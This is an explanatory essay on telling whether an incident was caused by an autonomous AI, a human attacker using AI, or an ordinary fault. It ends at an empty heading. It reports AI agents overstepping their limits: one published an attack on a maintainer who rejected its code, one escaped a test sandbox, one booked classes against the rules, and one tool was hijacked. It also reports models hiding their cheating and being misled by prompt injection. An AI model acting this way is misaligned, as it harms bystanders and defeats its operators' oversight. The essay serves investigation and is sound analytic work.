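# Telling whether a harmful incident was caused by an autonomous AI, a human attacker or an ordinary fault

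## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Attribution means establishing what or who caused a harmful incident. In computer security, it has mostly meant tracing an intrusion to a machine, then to a person, and sometimes to the government or gang behind that person. AI models can now operate computers by themselves, so investigators also have to consider whether an AI took the harmful steps without any person intending it to. Police, insurers and governments want the answer, and people with the power to order an emergency halt may want it much sooner. An emergency halt is an order to stop some set of AI systems quickly, and it can cover anything from one company's workload to all systems of a kind.

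### One outage, three explanations

An invented case shows why the cause of an incident can be hard to identify. At 9.40 on a Saturday night, a regional payment system stops working and every card payment in the area's restaurants fails. The engineer on call checks the system's records and finds that a maintenance account made about two hundred configuration changes in the minute before the failure, and that one server is sending a lot of data to an outside cloud service. Eleven minutes of records are also missing.

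The incident could be an ordinary fault, meaning a software bug, misconfiguration, equipment failure or staff mistake, with no attacker and no AI choosing the harmful act. For example, somebody may have scheduled an update for the quiet hours, and the update script kept retrying. The outgoing data would be the nightly backup, and the records would have a gap because a disk filled up.

The incident could also be human-directed AI use, where a person intends the harm and an AI carries out some or all of it. In this case, a gang bought the maintenance password, gave an AI access to the network and told it to copy what it could and then lock everything. The AI deleted the records of its arrival.

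The incident could also be autonomous AI action, which is a harmful act that an AI chose in pursuit of some task and that no person instructed or intended. In this case, the payment company uses an AI to clear failed transactions and told it that evening to finish the backlog by midnight. The AI changed the settings that were slowing it down, moved files to outside storage to make room, and restarted the recording service.

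Real outages have been about this confusing. Two of the European Central Bank's payment and settlement services ran into trouble from 08:07 on 27 February 2025. The cause was a defective hardware component, according to *On the treatment of settlement fails*, a statement from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. The bank's technicians first suspected the database. TimesLIVE's *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025) reports that they took ten hours to find and fix the problem, and that more than 15,000 mostly elderly and poor Greeks went without their welfare payments during that time. The bank ruled out foul play the same day, according to Business Day's *ECB's multi-trillion payments breakdown raises concerns in Europe* (2025). The payment system went down twice more within about a week in the summer of 2026, and the bank blamed a recent software update,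 according to a news report on the site of the exchange operator Euronext.

Late on Saturday 4 July 2026, an internal software server became unavailable at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The next day, responders found signs of a break-in. OpenAI's later technical report attributes both the break-in and the outage to the company's own AI systems, which were taking a test at the time.

People can intend an attack that an AI system carries out, so the absence of a human at the keyboard doesn't show that no human was behind it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which the company's model Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per hacking campaign. A year later, Google's threat researchers described Russian-speaking hackers running what they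 considered the first fully automated AI cyberattack, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026).

Many attacks involve little or no AI. Kutscher (2026) wrote in *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly summary from Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, that the vast majority of successful intrusions still stem from human and systemic failures. Such an attack is similar to human-directed AI use when it comes to blame, because a person intended it. But an emergency halt of AI systems would not end it, so in that respect it is closer to a hardware failure.

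### Models, agents and their records

An AI model is a computer program, usually built by learning from data, that turns inputs into outputs such as text or predictions. An AI agent is a model connected to tools (such as a web browser, a command line or a bank account) so that it can carry out many steps without a person approving each one. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent makes plans and adapts them as it goes, with little or no human oversight. Most of what agents do is routine. Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, describes a very small-scale case of autonomous AI action. In August 2026, a man asked his agent to book him a gym class, and the agent booked classes several weeks further ahead than the rules were supposed to allow and removed another customer from a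 waiting list.

The operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and sets its task. The model provider is the company that hosts the model and holds the account and usage records. In the invented case, the payment company would be the operator, and the provider would probably be an AI company that didn't know about the backlog. A provider can see what its own customers ask for and can close their accounts, as Anthropic did in the espionage case, but it cannot see what people do with other companies' models.

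Investigators may have no provider to ask about an open-weight model. Anyone can download its files, run them on private machines and alter them, and nobody has to keep records of its use. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) for the research organisation RAND, cites unmonitored access and modification as a reason problems with open models are harder to detect.

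A log is a time-stamped list of events that a computer system writes as it runs, such as logins, commands and changes to files. A transcript is the stored record of an agent's inputs, written reasoning, tool use and outputs. The payment system's log can show that the maintenance account changed two hundred settings, but only a transcript would contain the instruction that came before the changes and the reasons the model wrote down for making them.

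The written reasoning may be unreliable. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an experiment in which developers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, which can lead a model to hide the cheating instead of stopping. Text that misled an agent may also exist only while the agent is running, so *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents involving agents, calls for extensive records of each run, including the reasoning.

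A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. For dangerous skills such as hacking, developers run the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no route to the internet or to the company's other systems. OpenAI switches off some safeguards for these tests so that the results reflect the model's full ability. A respectable company can become the source of a break-in if an agent escapes the sandbox during such a test, because the agent has been given a hacking task and its safeguards are weakened. It will look like a criminal intruder to anyone who encounters it outside.

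### Four questions inside "who did it?"

The attribution problem is several problems, as Clark and Landau argued earlier about the internet. Practitioners already distinguish between the machine, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible. AI agents call for a slightly different division, because a model may take the place of the person at the keyboard and the result may be one that no one wanted.

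| Question | Where investigators look | What the answer is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Which machine or account acted? | The victim's logs | Cutting off the immediate harm |
| Which model was it? | Provider records, the transcript | Stopping the same model elsewhere |
| Who operated it? | Account and payment records, seized computers, informants | Reaching someone who can switch it off; later, liability |
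| Did anyone intend the harm? | The task as given, the operator's messages, testimony | Prosecution, retaliation, public blame |

Some answers can come long before others. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced an intrusion on 16 July 2026, it knew that an autonomous agent system had carried it out, but not which model was involved or who was running the system (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

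Identifying an agent's operator does not show whether the operator intended the harm. Ezell and colleagues discuss prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or email and an agent that reads them follows them. The outsider, not the agent's operator, is then to blame. Operators can also disguise harmful intent. In the espionage case, the attackers told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm, so an investigator who read only the instructions might have thought the operation was well-meant.

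The narrowest kind of emergency halt requires identifying only the machine or account. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, a 2016 essay for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Lin imagines an administrator who sees files vanishing from his computer during an attack that comes through a machine in Arkansas. The machine's owner is an 84-year-old woman who doesn't know about the attack. The administrator should block her computer anyway and leave the question of her innocence for later. A halt that reaches beyond one machine also requires identifying the model, since suspending one company's model does little good if the agent runs on another's. Identifying the operator is useful mainly so that there is someone to call.

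Whether there is anyone to prosecute depends on intent. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that some legal experts expect criminal investigators to face an extremely high burden where nothing suggests that the developers designed their models to break into other networks. A government that retaliates also needs to know whom it is punishing and for what. But responders can order a halt before intent is established. Intent has some bearing on whether the halt will last, because an attacker who loses one machine may move to another, as Lin notes, whereas an agent with no one behind it has nobody to restart it. That affects what responders should watch for afterwards more than whether they can order a halt.

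Lin observes that traditional attribution usually begins after investigators have decided that an incident involved foul play. With AI agents, that decision is often the hard part, because an agent given a harmless task can leave much the same traces as a thief.

### What the evidence can contribute

Ezell and colleagues sort the useful information about an agent into activity logs, system documentation, and details of its tools. The logs, which they define to include the prompts and the reasoning, let an investigator follow the agent step by step. Documentation can show a flaw in the training or the standing instructions. Such a flaw would affect every copy of the agent, which is a reason to consider halting the other copies too. Details of the tools can show that the agent had far more access than its task required, or that a tool was broken.

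Technical traces are most useful for identifying machines. Lin argues that investigators who want to link a machine to a person or a government also need informants, intercepted messages, the history of earlier attacks and a view of who stood to gain. They also have to collect the records before they are deleted. Kutscher describes intruders who stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so no record remained of how the intruders got in.

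Other evidence comes from outside the incident. Records of past outages, market crashes and worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) give some idea of how often first suspicions were wrong. Experiments can measure how well analysts judge a cause from partial information, and crisis exercises let researchers watch officials make decisions before they know the cause. Decision analysis compares the harm from halting too early with the harm from waiting. Statutes determine who may order a halt and how soon a victim has to report the incident.

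### Three clocks

Time to detect runs from the first harmful act until somebody notices that something is wrong. Time to contain runs from that moment until the harm stops spreading. Time to attribute also starts when somebody notices, and it ends when investigators have an answer they are prepared to act on. Each of the four questions can have its own time to attribute.

People notice quickly when payment cards stop working in restaurants, but quiet theft takes longer to detect. The median intrusion that Mandiant investigated in 2025 had gone unnoticed for 14 days, and the median espionage case for 122 days. Victims found the first evidence themselves in only 52 percent of its investigations.

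Defenders have little time to contain an intrusion. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reports that criminals in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to spread from the first machine they entered to others, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. Mandiant measured the time between one criminal group gaining entry and a second group taking over, and found that the median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Both firms sell protection against such attacks and see mainly their own customers' cases, so their figures may not apply to everyone. Mandiant attributes the 22 seconds to the first group increasingly installing the second group's tools in advance, so speed alone is poor evidence that an AI is responsible.

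Even so, agents act quickly. At its peak, the espionage campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second. At two per second, an agent makes 1,200 requests in the ten minutes an engineer might need to find a laptop and log in. Responders can use AI too, but their analysis can still take hours. Hugging Face says it used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

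Attribution takes longer still. Lin wrote that it can take even skilled teams weeks or months, and warned that early judgements are generally less believable than later ones because they rest on less information. Anthropic was about as well placed as an investigator can be, because the attackers used accounts on its own service. It noticed the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025, spent ten days mapping it, and publicly named a Chinese state-sponsored group on 13 November. It may have reached that conclusion earlier and waited to publish, so two months is roughly the upper limit on how long the attribution took.

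Responders have to decide early whether to order a halt, while the harm may still be spreading and they can only guess at the cause. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an AI escaping human control should trigger an emergency response. The engineer in the invented case can disable the maintenance account at 9.50 without knowing whether a script, a gang or the company's own agent was using it. Asking a provider to suspend a model that thousands of other businesses depend on is a much bigger request, and she does not yet know whether a model is involved.

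## When an AI can be said to have acted on its own

In the invented outage, nobody told the payment company's agent to change two hundred settings, so in one sense it acted on its own. But a manager gave it the backlog and the midnight deadline, somebody in IT let it use the maintenance account, and the engineer on call could have switched it off if she had known it was running. Whether an AI acted autonomously therefore depends on at least five questions: who set the goal, who chose the means, who authorised the access, who could have intervened, and who foresaw the harm. The answer may be the AI for one question and people for the others.

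### What the published scales measure

Engineers have graded the autonomy of machines for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of a company's own agents, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. It grades AI agents on the five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025).

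Those levels depend on what remains for the user to do. At level 1 the user directs the work and the agent helps when asked. At level 2 the two share the planning and the work. At level 3 the agent takes the lead but consults the user about preferences and expertise. At level 4 the agent needs the user only to resolve an obstacle, such as a missing password, or to approve a consequential step. At level 5 the user can only watch and press an emergency off-switch.

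Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user, as distinct from how much the agent can do. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but has only a calculator is highly autonomous and nearly harmless. An agent with many powerful tools has little autonomy if it stops to ask before every step.

The scale helps investigators work out who could have intervened and, to some extent, who chose the means, but it is much less useful on the other matters. A charity and a gang could both run level 4 agents, so the level doesn't reveal whose goal the agent was pursuing or whether anyone expected harm. The scale also leaves out the owner of the network that the agent enters. It describes an agent's design, whereas investigators have to establish what happened during the incident. Feng and colleagues raise the problem of users who approve everything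 without reading it. The scale would class such a user as an approver even though nobody is checking the agent's actions.

Other scales define the levels of autonomy differently. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) uses a scale from 0 to 5, on which an agent at level 3 decides for itself when to hand control back to a person and when to keep it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. If an incident counted as autonomous only when the agent was at the top of the scale, hardly any incidents would qualify, even among those that no person wanted.

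### Two thefts that people directed

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, an AI did most of the work towards somebody else's goal. The hackers chose about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. In one example from Anthropic's full report, Claude spent one to four hours looking for a way into a network and testing it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude worked on a stolen database for two to six hours, and a person spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to take. People also had to authorise the use of stolen passwords to move further into a network.

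Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work covers only the tactical work and leaves out the software framework that ran the campaign. The company based the estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people built the framework and that building it was the hardest part. He thought the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten, and he called it "not fully automatic".

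In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90 percent figure and called the campaign "a hybrid model". Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, criticised Anthropic for not publishing indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have breached their systems. Klein replied to similar criticism that the company had shared these privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, pointed out that outsiders still couldn't tell how often people had to step in.

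Anthropic and its critics agree that people picked the targets and supervised the critical decisions. That is enough to settle who set the goal and who foresaw the harm, so the exact percentage, though disputed, matters less than it may seem.

Anthropic had "high confidence" that the group worked for the Chinese state. Klein cited infrastructure and behaviour that overlapped with earlier Chinese groups, and targets that would have suited China's Ministry of State Security. The group also worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence he couldn't disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they had private ones, and suggested that the hackers wanted people to notice. The working hours are also evidence about autonomy, because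 software can run at any hour. If the work stopped when the staff went home, it probably depended on them.

People also planned the Binance theft, but the AI belonged to the victim. Hackers took more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, on or about 29 October 2026. The money was gone within minutes, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026). The FBI publicly blamed North Korea that Saturday, about two days later, Radcliffe (2026) reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. The bureau tied the theft to a hacking campaign called TraderTraitor and, according to Greig (2026) in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, published a list of the addresses where the thieves were keeping the money.

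Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered in November 2026, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. Because the tool was a legitimate part of Binance's systems, an investigator who saw only its actions might easily have suspected a company agent that had gone wrong.

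### An agent with little supervision

Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026 one of them, Scott Shambaugh, turned down a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human to take part in new contributions. An 1,100-word attack on him then appeared on the agent's blog. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running a personal AI agent on one's own machine, and nobody knew whose agent it was.

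In the blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh plotted the agent's activity on GitHub, which hosts the project's code. The agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the post attacking Shambaugh eight hours in. No person works like that, so this pattern is good evidence that software was doing the work. As Shambaugh acknowledged, a person could still have told the software to write the post.

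The operator came forward anonymously some days later and called the agent a kind of social experiment. Shambaugh published the operator's account. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about it, and the operator mostly sent it replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance, but the denial includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", where a "not" seems to be missing.

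The agent's file of standing instructions included the line "Don't stand down" and a direction to push back against bullying by humans or AIs. It also included an instruction not to be an asshole. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the attack without anyone instructing or approving it, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. These are guesses by the victim of the attack, and the operator is anonymous and could have invented the file. But the agent's later apology and the absence of further attacks fit the first explanation better than they fit a troll, and this is the strongest of the four cases for autonomous AI action.

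Even here, the operator set the broader goal, told the agent to keep a blog and let it publish the attack unreviewed. It may be true both that nobody foresaw the attack and that somebody should have. *When AI goes rogue*, a note on liability by the law firm BTO, treats what somebody should have foreseen as important in its own right, along with who had control and what safeguards existed.

### People posing as agents

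Moltbook, a forum reserved for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days its agents appeared to be founding a religion and issuing manifestos against humanity, and the screenshots made international news. Then the security firm Wiz found that the site's database was open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reported that 17,000 humans were behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. Wiz's Gal Nagli wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that the platform couldn't distinguish an AI from "just a human with a script". According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*, anyone with an exposed access token could also have acted as somebody else's agent. A threatening post could therefore have come from an agent, its owner or a stranger.

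Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to distinguish autonomous accounts from human-influenced ones by the timing of their posts. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly regular intervals. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their mean. An account that posts every four hours on average, with a standard deviation of 72 minutes, scores 0.3. Li classed accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3 percent as autonomous, 54.8 percent as human-influenced and 29.9 percent as unclear.

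Li also traced six viral themes and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. Three began with accounts that posted irregularly. The anti-human manifestos began with an account in the unclear range, but their share of posts fell from 0.43 percent to 0.06 percent after a 44-hour shutdown that forced owners to log their agents in again. Li took the fall as a sign that people had been keeping the theme going.

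The method has serious weaknesses. Li concedes that a person can tell an agent what to write and let it post on schedule, so regular timing doesn't show who chose the content. Neither the content of the posts nor the characteristics of the owners' accounts matched the timing scores, which left the shutdown as the main check on the method. But Li says in one passage that the human-influenced accounts came back first after the shutdown, and in another that the autonomous ones did. It is safer to read the percentages as shares of regular and irregular posters than as shares of AIs and people.

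Wiz's discovery independently supports the wider finding that people were behind much of what looked like AI behaviour, so that finding doesn't depend on Li's thresholds. Anyone who had called for an emergency halt because of the manifestos might have been trying to stop people rather than AIs.

The table scores the four cases. For Moltbook, the harm in question is the false alarm about hostile AI.

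| | Espionage campaign | Matplotlib attack | Moltbook manifestos | Binance theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The hackers | The operator set the coding task; the agent probably chose to attack | Probably people, in many cases | The hackers |
| Who chose the means? | Mostly Claude | Probably the agent | Unclear | Mainly the hackers |
| Who authorised the access? | The hackers, without any right to | The operator | The platform, which let almost anyone in | Binance gave the tool its access; the hackers took it over |
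| Who could have intervened? | The hackers; Anthropic | The operator; GitHub | The agents' owners; the platform | Binance, for a few minutes |
| Who foresaw the harm? | The hackers | Perhaps nobody | Unclear | The hackers |

### Whether the distinction is worth keeping

Shambaugh came to think that people cared too much about whether the agent had acted alone. Shambaugh called this "a distinction with little difference", because targeted harassment takes little effort and is hard to trace whether a few bad actors drive large swarms of agents or badly supervised agents rewrite their own goals. Most of the experts in Live Science's article were similarly worried about the espionage campaign whether Claude had done 50 percent of the work or 90 percent.

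Safety engineers have a more theoretical reason to play down the distinction. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a method that treats an accident as a failure of the controls around a system. A system can do harm even when every component works as its makers intended. An investigator using this method would care less about who was to blame for the matplotlib attack than about the fact that nobody had to approve a post before it went up.

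One of Shambaugh's readers disagreed in the comments, arguing that "who actually did it is very important" because blurring the distinction lets people pass off deliberate harm as an innocent error. The distinction also affects how to stop the harm in an emergency. Stopping or arresting a person who is directing the AI should stop the harm, but if no one is directing it, somebody has to stop the software.

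This stopping test works well on the espionage campaign. Klein said Claude didn't move from scouting a target to attacking it until a person had reviewed the results, so arresting the hackers would probably have left it waiting for approval. But the test doesn't reliably separate intended harm from unintended harm. A gang could build the same framework without the approval steps, and the attack would continue after the gang's arrest, just as a worm keeps spreading whatever its author wanted. The matplotlib attack was probably unintended, but the operator was still the right person to contact. After Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, the agent's activity on GitHub stopped.

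When an outage follows a careless instruction, such as an order to clear the payment backlog by midnight, the people who would drop the distinction have a good case. The manager who gave the order and the agent both contributed, and the company needs narrower access and better instructions however it divides the blame. Arresting the manager would not stop the agent, but she can switch it off and presumably would be glad to. The distinction matters again only if she might have been vague on purpose, which is roughly the possibility to which Shambaugh gave 20 percent.

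Cases involving hidden text are harder to classify. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) cites laboratory experiments in which OpenClaw agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, and Li mentions research that found planted instructions in 2.6 percent of Moltbook's content. An agent that reads such an instruction stays at the same level of autonomy, but someone new has set its goal. A single scale of autonomy doesn't show that change, which is the most important fact about the incident. The stopping test is also hard to apply, because arresting the outsider doesn't remove the text, and other agents may read it later. Responders need to stop the agent and take down the page, and they can do both before they know who wrote the text.

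An agent can also keep running after its operator loses interest, falls ill or dies, if the server bill is paid automatically. Needing an approval may not stop a level 4 agent either. In Feng and colleagues' illustration, one that asks for an access key and doesn't get it changes its method and carries on. The stopping test is most useful in these cases because there is nobody to arrest or telephone, and responders know at once that they need the hosting company, the model provider or the platform. But the matplotlib agent's operator switched between models from several providers, so suspending any one of them might not have stopped it.

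It is therefore still worth distinguishing cases where an AI acted on its own from those where it didn't, but the distinction has to be drawn separately for two purposes. People deciding whether to call a halt need to know whether the harm will continue if the people involved do nothing more, and who can end it, while prosecutors need to know who set the goal and who foresaw the result.

### A classification investigators could apply

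The classes below combine intention with what would stop the harm.

| Class | What the evidence has to show | What would probably stop the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fault | There was no attacker, and no AI chose the harmful act | Repairing the system |
| Human-directed, with approvals | A person intended the harm, and the AI waited for that person at key steps | Arresting the person or closing their accounts |
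| Human-directed, self-running | A person intended the harm, and the AI needed nothing further from them | Stopping the AI as well as the person |
| Hijacked agent | An outsider intended the harm and used somebody else's agent | Switching off the agent and shutting the outsider out |
| Autonomous, operator reachable | No person intended the harm, and the operator can still switch the agent off | Contacting the operator |
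| Autonomous, operator absent | No person intended the harm, and no operator responds | Going to the host, provider or platform |
| Person posing as an AI | A person did it by hand or with a simple script | The same measures as for any human attacker |
| Cannot be determined | The evidence fits more than one class | A step that works for every class still possible |

The espionage campaign is human-directed with approvals, and Binance's tool was a hijacked agent. The matplotlib attack is probably autonomous with a reachable operator, although the operator would have counted as absent for the first few days. The Moltbook manifestos need to be classified one post at a time, and many will stay in the last row.

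An investigator who writes "cannot be determined" should also list the classes that remain possible and the evidence that would separate them, so that readers know whether more evidence could settle the case. In the matplotlib case, the missing evidence is the operator's messages to the agent and the history of its instruction file. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw stores full transcripts on the machine where it runs. If the operator kept them, the transcripts could show whether anyone asked for the attack.

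## Outages suspected as attacks that turned out to be faults

Showing that an incident was an ordinary fault can take a long time, because investigators have to look for an attacker who may not exist. People wondered whether each of the five outages below was an attack, and each turned out to be a fault. AI agents caused none of them, but anyone who suspects an agent after an outage can make the same mistakes.

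### Two hours at Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. On 18 November 2025, visitors to many of those sites started getting error pages. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed post-mortem the same day.

At 11:05, engineers changed the permissions on a database. Every five minutes, a query to that database built a file for Cloudflare's bot detector, a machine-learning model that estimates whether a request comes from a person or a program. The file lists the traits, or features, that the model uses. After the change, the query had access to a second set of tables, so it returned many duplicate rows. The software that read the file could take at most 200 features, well above the roughly 60 that the model used. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed.

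Cloudflare's post-mortem gives two times for the first errors, 11:20 in the text and 11:28 in the timeline. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and people were investigating a minute later.

The errors then came and went because Cloudflare was rolling out the permission change to one part of the database at a time. The query ran every five minutes and produced a bad file only when it ran on a part that already had the change, so the whole network could fail or recover with each run. Internal errors rarely behave like this, and the team began to suspect a DDoS attack, in which an attacker floods a service with traffic from many machines and can turn that traffic on and off. The errors became constant once the change had reached every part of the database.

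Cloudflare's status page also went down. The page runs on another company's equipment, with no connection to Cloudflare's network, so a fault inside Cloudflare shouldn't have affected it. Some of the team concluded that an attacker was targeting both the network and the page. In the internal chat, staff worried that this was the next in a recent series of very large attacks by Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices. Cloudflare later called the page's failure a coincidence, without explaining its cause.

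Until 13:05 the team concentrated on a storage service that was responding badly. Redirecting traffic and limiting accounts didn't solve the problem. They then switched the storage service and a login service to an older version of the traffic software, and the damage eased. By 13:37 they were confident that the bot detector's file was the trigger. They stopped producing new files at 14:24 and had a good one in place worldwide by 14:30. Everything was back to normal at 17:06.

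The team therefore took a little over two hours to identify the cause. Half an hour earlier, it had reduced the harm with a step that didn't require knowing the cause. The full repair had to wait for the diagnosis, because nobody fighting a flood of traffic would have thought of replacing a list of features. Cloudflare has since promised more "kill switches", which would let staff turn off a single software feature across the whole network.

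### A pump, an update and two blackouts

In November 2011, a water pump failed at a small utility near Springfield, Illinois. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Sorry Vladimir, our bad*, a computer contractor found a login from a Russian address in the control system's logs and told the Environmental Protection Agency. On 10 November, the state's terrorism and intelligence centre issued a report called "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion", which somebody leaked. *Comedy of Errors Led to False 'Water-Pump Hack' Report* (Zetter, 2011) describes dozens of sensational stories, some comparing the incident to Stuxnet, the worm that had damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges.

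ICS-CERT, the federal team for industrial control systems, heard about the report on 16 November and sent people to the site to interview staff, inspect the equipment and collect logs. A week later, its *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) announced that the team and the FBI had found no evidence of an intrusion, though the team still didn't know why the pump had failed.

The login came from Jim Mimlitz, whose firm had helped set up the control system. He had logged in to do some troubleshooting while on holiday in Russia, five months before the pump failed. Investigators had assumed that somebody had stolen his password. Mimlitz told the Associated Press (2011) that a phone call would have cleared the matter up quickly.

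When Windows computers around the world crashed on 19 July 2024, a phone call helped the White House find out whether it was an attack. The Situation Room called Anne Neuberger, who led cybersecurity at the White House, at 4 a.m. She called the chief executive of CrowdStrike, whose security software was on the affected machines, and he told her it wasn't an attack, according to The Record's *IT teams scramble to recover from CrowdStrike incident*. Washington's cyber officials were at first relieved, the journalist David Sanger wrote in an analysis quoted by ASIS International, a security association. They had spent two years worrying about Volt Typhoon, malware that China had placed in American infrastructure.

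CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* (2024) reports that the company released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC and corrected it at 05:27. The correction came more than two hours before Neuberger's phone rang, whether she was on Washington time or already in Colorado for that day's conference. Computers that had already crashed still needed to be repaired by hand.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) gave the full explanation on 6 August. A new type of detection rule was supposed to check 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier rules and those used in testing accepted anything in the 21st position, so the mismatch did no harm. One of the new rules looked for a specific value there, so the program tried to read a 21st item that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

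The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 came less than two years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so sabotage was an obvious possibility. A joint US-Canadian task force found no evidence of saboteurs or malicious insiders in its interim report that November, according to IT World Canada. It found that alarm software had failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, which left staff unable to contain the trouble before it spread. *Tracking the Blackout bug* (The Register, 2004) reports that the bug was in software with about four million lines of code.

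The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) submitted its final report on 31 March 2004, seven and a half months after the blackout. It put most of the blame on FirstEnergy for poor communications, inadequate training and failing to trim trees near power lines. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, the North American body for grid reliability, traced the causes to decisions and omissions by people and organisations, and rejected "the alarm processor failed" as a sufficient explanation. Finding the software bug is enough for someone asking whether to suspect sabotage, but preventing the next blackout also requires understanding those decisions and omissions.

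Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. Officials wondered about a cyberattack, according to the World Economic Forum (2025), and the Spanish prime minister said he was ruling nothing out. The next day, a judge at the Audiencia Nacional (2025), Spain's national high court, opened an inquiry into possible cyberterrorism. The judge noted in the order that 15 gigawatts of generation, about 60 percent of what the country was using, had been lost in five seconds. The judge cited no evidence of an attack and opened the inquiry because the cause was unknown and cyberterrorism was one possibility.

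After Spain's blackout, a manager at Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, ruled out an incident at the company's own control centre, based on the analysis done so far (Clark and Weise, 2025, *Spanish grid operator rules out cyberattack for causing blackout*). An attacker could still have gone through one of the many other companies that run power plants. *Grid operator rules out cyberattack as cause of Spain's blackout* (Catalan News, 2025) reported the statement more broadly, as ruling out a cyberattack.

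A committee set up by the Spanish government looked at those companies too. Its six rapid-reaction teams collected about 133 gigabytes of data, and the work on digital systems took more than 1,200 hours. They first examined the 15 minutes before the blackout, then went back as far as seven days. They also compared the evidence with attacks on other countries' grids and watched the forums where hackers claim credit. By mid-June, seven weeks after the blackout, the committee had found no sign of a cyberattack in the organisations it examined. It had found many security weaknesses, but no sign that anyone had used them.

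Investigators from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, took almost eleven months to investigate the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Their *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes a chain reaction with no single root cause. Voltage on the Spanish grid was rising, and power plants disconnect automatically when it gets too high. Some of those plants had been helping to hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Each disconnection therefore pushed the voltage up further and made others more likely. Equipment that could have lowered it had to be switched by hand, and the operators ran out of time.

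### Why the faults looked like attacks

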